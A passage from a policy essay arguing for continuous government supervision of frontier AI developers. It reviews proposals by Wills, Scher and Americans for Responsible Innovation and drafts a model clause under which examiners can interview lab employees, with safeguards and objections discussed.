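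| Regime | Obstacle it removes | May an employee refuse? | May she bring a lawyer? | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The company's choice of who talks, and contracts that discourage talking | Yes, unless the NRC subpoenas her | Yes | Davis-Besse, 2002 |
| Workplace safety | The company's presence in the room | Yes, unless the agency compels testimony | In practice, though the statute doesn't mention it | Texas City, 2005 |
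| Banking | Long gaps between visits, and the fear of losing privilege | Usually, unless the agency compels testimony | Yes, if the agency compels her to appear | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |

### The case for supervising labs

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee labs roughly as they oversee banks. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion to act on it. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels without opening a formal investigation. They might respond to a problem by giving informal advice, ordering changes to a model, imposing a delay or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence.

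Under Wills' scheme, a law would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. A lab could therefore avoid interviews only by giving up frontier training. The government would start with regular reports and advice on safe practices, and could become stricter if it found serious dangers. Wills thinks this suits AI because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules and many of the worst risks are still speculative.

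He doesn't recommend supervision for every industry. His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), sets three conditions:

- no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal
- the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion
- supervision could actually achieve it

Wills believes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, since governments have barely tried the alternatives. California's transparency law is less than a year old, and nobody knows yet whether strict liability or compulsory audits would be enough. The second depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. A reader who thinks loss of control is unlikely could accept everything else Wills says and still prefer audits.

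*Dedicated continuous supervision* also argues from timing. Labs concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models, but some of the gravest risks may arise earlier, while a company uses an unreleased model for its own research. An inspector who arrives just before a launch would miss them. The essay adds that intensive supervision is affordable only when there are few companies to watch, and it counts three to six US companies at the frontier. It acknowledges that intensive supervision of nuclear power and banking may have arisen partly for political reasons, so its use there doesn't prove that it works best.

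The essay is less supportive of stationing inspectors inside labs. Bank supervisors can do most of their work remotely, and British bank regulators tend not to keep staff on site. Remote supervision is probably right for documents and model tests. But for interviews, an office in the building seems more valuable than the essay suggests, because an engineer can mention something odd over coffee that she would never put in an email to the government.

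*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes full-time auditors, modelled on the NRC's resident inspectors, in selected high-risk AI organisations. They would check for banned research under an international agreement that halted the development of superintelligent AI. Scher expects automated checks of code and of models' outputs to be among the best ways to monitor declared organisations. He considers record-keeping, with disclosure on request, easier to introduce than auditors but weaker as evidence. A country could adopt the auditors without the halt, but it would have to give them a broader set of questions to ask.

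In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed domestic legislation in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) to create a standing federal examination team modelled on the Federal Reserve's. The team would check whether each developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework met federal minimum standards. Companies would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, including the share of AI-produced work that a human had reviewed.

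In a fictional sequel, ARI describes a team of 10 to 12 examiners at a company called Unicorn AI. After two years there, they notice that a safety evaluation now takes two weeks instead of six, and they know to ask why. They also file their own estimates of how much research the company has automated, and the agency compares these estimates with the company's figures. Everyone in this invented story behaves sensibly, but it still gives a good idea of what continuous presence could add to a thirty-day model test.

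Examiners also need someone who can act on what they find. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a supervisor with the authority to stop a system, which outside evaluators lack. It adds that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. After the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, it seems fair to expect supervisors, as well as labs, to show that they have used or tested theirs.

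### A model interview clause

ARI's blueprint sets no rules for interviews. A clause that did so might read as follows, with "the agency" meaning whichever body Congress chose:

1. An examiner may question any current or former employee or contractor of a covered developer about the safety and security of its models, including models used only inside the company. She doesn't need to suspect a violation.
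2. She gives the person two working days' notice, or none if delay could lead to serious harm. She need not notify the company.
3. Nobody may attend or listen on the company's behalf, or ask the person afterwards what she said.
4. The person may bring a lawyer of her own choosing. If she wants an independent lawyer, the agency pays for one from fees on covered developers. The agency may exclude a lawyer who also represents the company only on concrete evidence that he would obstruct the interview.
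5. The person may decline a routine interview. After a serious incident, or when it has specific grounds to suspect a severe danger, the agency may order her to answer under oath, subject to her privileges.
6. The company may not punish anyone for a truthful answer or for declining a routine interview, and no contract may forbid an answer.
7. The agency keeps answers confidential and may share them only with federal bodies that the law names. Privileged information that an examiner receives stays privileged against everyone else. The agency may not impose a penalty for a truthful answer alone.
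8. The person or the company may ask a federal court to limit or stop questioning that goes beyond this clause. The court rules within ten days.
9. The no-contact rule and the Paperwork Reduction Act do not prevent or delay these interviews.

The definition of a covered developer determines how many people the clause reaches. ARI would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That approach suits interviews, because a question about why managers ignored a warning concerns the company more than any one model. Congress could instead limit the clause to safety staff, much as California's SB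 53 limits its strongest whistleblower protection. Fewer engineers would face questions, but officials would have no right under the clause to question people who work on training and see a problem first.

Two days' notice is a compromise. NRC inspectors arrive unannounced, which makes sense when an operator with warning could tidy up a control room. Warning an engineer carries less risk because her memory is harder to alter, and she may need the time to find a lawyer. If the company were also notified, it could, perhaps with good intentions, prepare her for the questions.

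The ban on company representatives follows the workplace-safety statute but also covers managers. Allowing a silent company observer instead would reassure the lab about its secrets, but it would also let the lab learn who had criticised whom. Scher suggests that, under an international agreement, a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A domestic agency could guard against misconduct by letting the person interviewed read and correct the examiner's notes. Recording every interview would be more accurate, but recordings would be more valuable to thieves than notes.

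Congress could also ban lawyers from representing both the company and the employee, which would be simpler and would spare junior staff from having to turn down the company's lawyer. The clause instead keeps the NRC's standard, because some engineers will trust that lawyer and shouldn't lose their choice without a reason. Offering free independent lawyers gives engineers a real alternative. If an engineer still picks the company's lawyer, that weakens the third rule, because the lawyer will hear everything. The examiner should tell her this before they start.

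The right to decline an interview is the most debatable choice. If every interview were compulsory, the company couldn't quietly encourage staff to refuse, and an engineer who wanted to talk could say she had to. But she might then answer questions in a monthly chat about evaluations as guardedly as in a deposition. Voluntary interviews should produce franker answers from those who agree, but the agency would hear less from everyone else. If nearly all the staff at one lab declined, the agency could treat that as a reason to examine the lab's documents more closely.

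The ban on retaliation protects an answer whether or not it revealed a danger or a crime, so it covers an engineer who replies to an ordinary question and would otherwise be unprotected. Congress could add SB 53's burden of proof, though employers would complain that an underperforming worker could use an interview to avoid discipline.

The rule on penalties comes from ARI's principle that no developer should suffer for a truthful disclosure alone. If an engineer reveals a violation, the agency can still punish the company after confirming the violation from logs or other evidence. A stricter alternative would keep interview notes away from enforcement staff entirely. That might encourage candour, but after a disaster the public would find it hard to accept that examiners had known about a crime and told nobody who could prosecute it.

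Courts review the questioning only after it has started, because examiners who needed a judge's approval for each conversation would save interviews for emergencies. The company can challenge questions about pay negotiations or political opinions, but it can't use a lawsuit to demand a list of everyone the examiner has met. If the company objects to the examiner entering its building, she may still need a warrant, but she could hold the interview somewhere else.

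### Objections and replies

The likeliest failure is that examiners become too sympathetic to the labs. They would spend years among clever, well-paid people who might hire them later. *Dedicated continuous supervision* accepts that supervision makes this problem worse, since supervisors have a lot of discretion and do much of their work in secret. It quotes a list of remedies from Wills' full paper, including:

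- rotating supervisors between companies at least every five years
- requiring a gap of several years before a company can hire its former supervisor
- examining the same issue at several companies at once
- having another organisation review the supervisors' work

Federal law already bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised, but only for a year. For AI, a ban of several years could deter researchers from joining the government, because their knowledge would be out of date by the time they could return to industry. A one-year ban combined with frequent rotation of examiners may be more realistic. Because there are only a handful of labs, the agency could also send two examiners from different teams to interview the same engineers and compare their notes.

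Examiners would also give spies a new target. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that hackers had broken into its email and reached highly sensitive information about banks' finances. An AI regulator with notes on every frontier lab would be at least as attractive a target. It could limit the damage from a breach by leaving model weights and training code at the labs, which *Dedicated continuous supervision* also recommends, and by asking staff what a model did instead of how to build it. Interview notes would have to stay on computers not connected to the internet. Some risk would remain, and Congress has to weigh it against the risk that officials learn of a dangerous model too late.

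Staff who know that an examiner can ask about any meeting may become guarded, holding fewer frank meetings or no longer writing down their doubts. Bank supervisors have faced this problem for years. Financial companies forbid staff to discuss work on personal messaging services so that supervisors can later read the messages, but colleagues can still talk privately in person. The protections in the clause should help, and so should routine, since interviews become less alarming with repetition. An agency could test whether staff are becoming guarded by checking a sample of their answers against logs and seeing whether the answers get vaguer over time. If the answers do get vaguer, the agency should probably ask fewer questions.

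Officials could also use interviews arbitrarily, for example to harass a company whose leader had annoyed the president. This is a serious worry in 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the June restrictions on Anthropic's models and a request that OpenAI temporarily hold back GPT-5.6 as a licensing system in all but name. Scher warns that governments could misuse monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A court can stop questions that fall outside the clause, but it will have more trouble judging whether an examiner had good reasons to visit one lab ten times. The agency could publish how many interviews it held at each company and explain large differences.

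The government's power to act on what inspectors learn in interviews needs its own limits. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A company could tolerate a three-day delay more easily than an open-ended informal request. Three days may be too short for examiners to understand an unfamiliar failure, but the order would stay in force for a limited time while the judge considered the extension.

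Skilled inspectors are scarce. With 10 to 12 examiners at each of five labs, the agency would need 50 to 60 people on site, about twice CAISI's reported staff, not counting anyone hired to test models. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules, and fees from the labs could cover higher salaries. Even so, many of the best candidates will prefer to build models.

The agency could start with two people instead of full teams. They could hold the monthly interviews that Wasil and colleagues suggested, and experienced engineers could join them for a few days when a subject was especially technical. They would miss a lot, since even the full-time inspectors at Davis-Besse looked at a warning sign without understanding it. But they would start learning which questions to ask, and Congress could tie the team's growth to the labs' spending on training so that the team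 didn't shrink as the companies grew.
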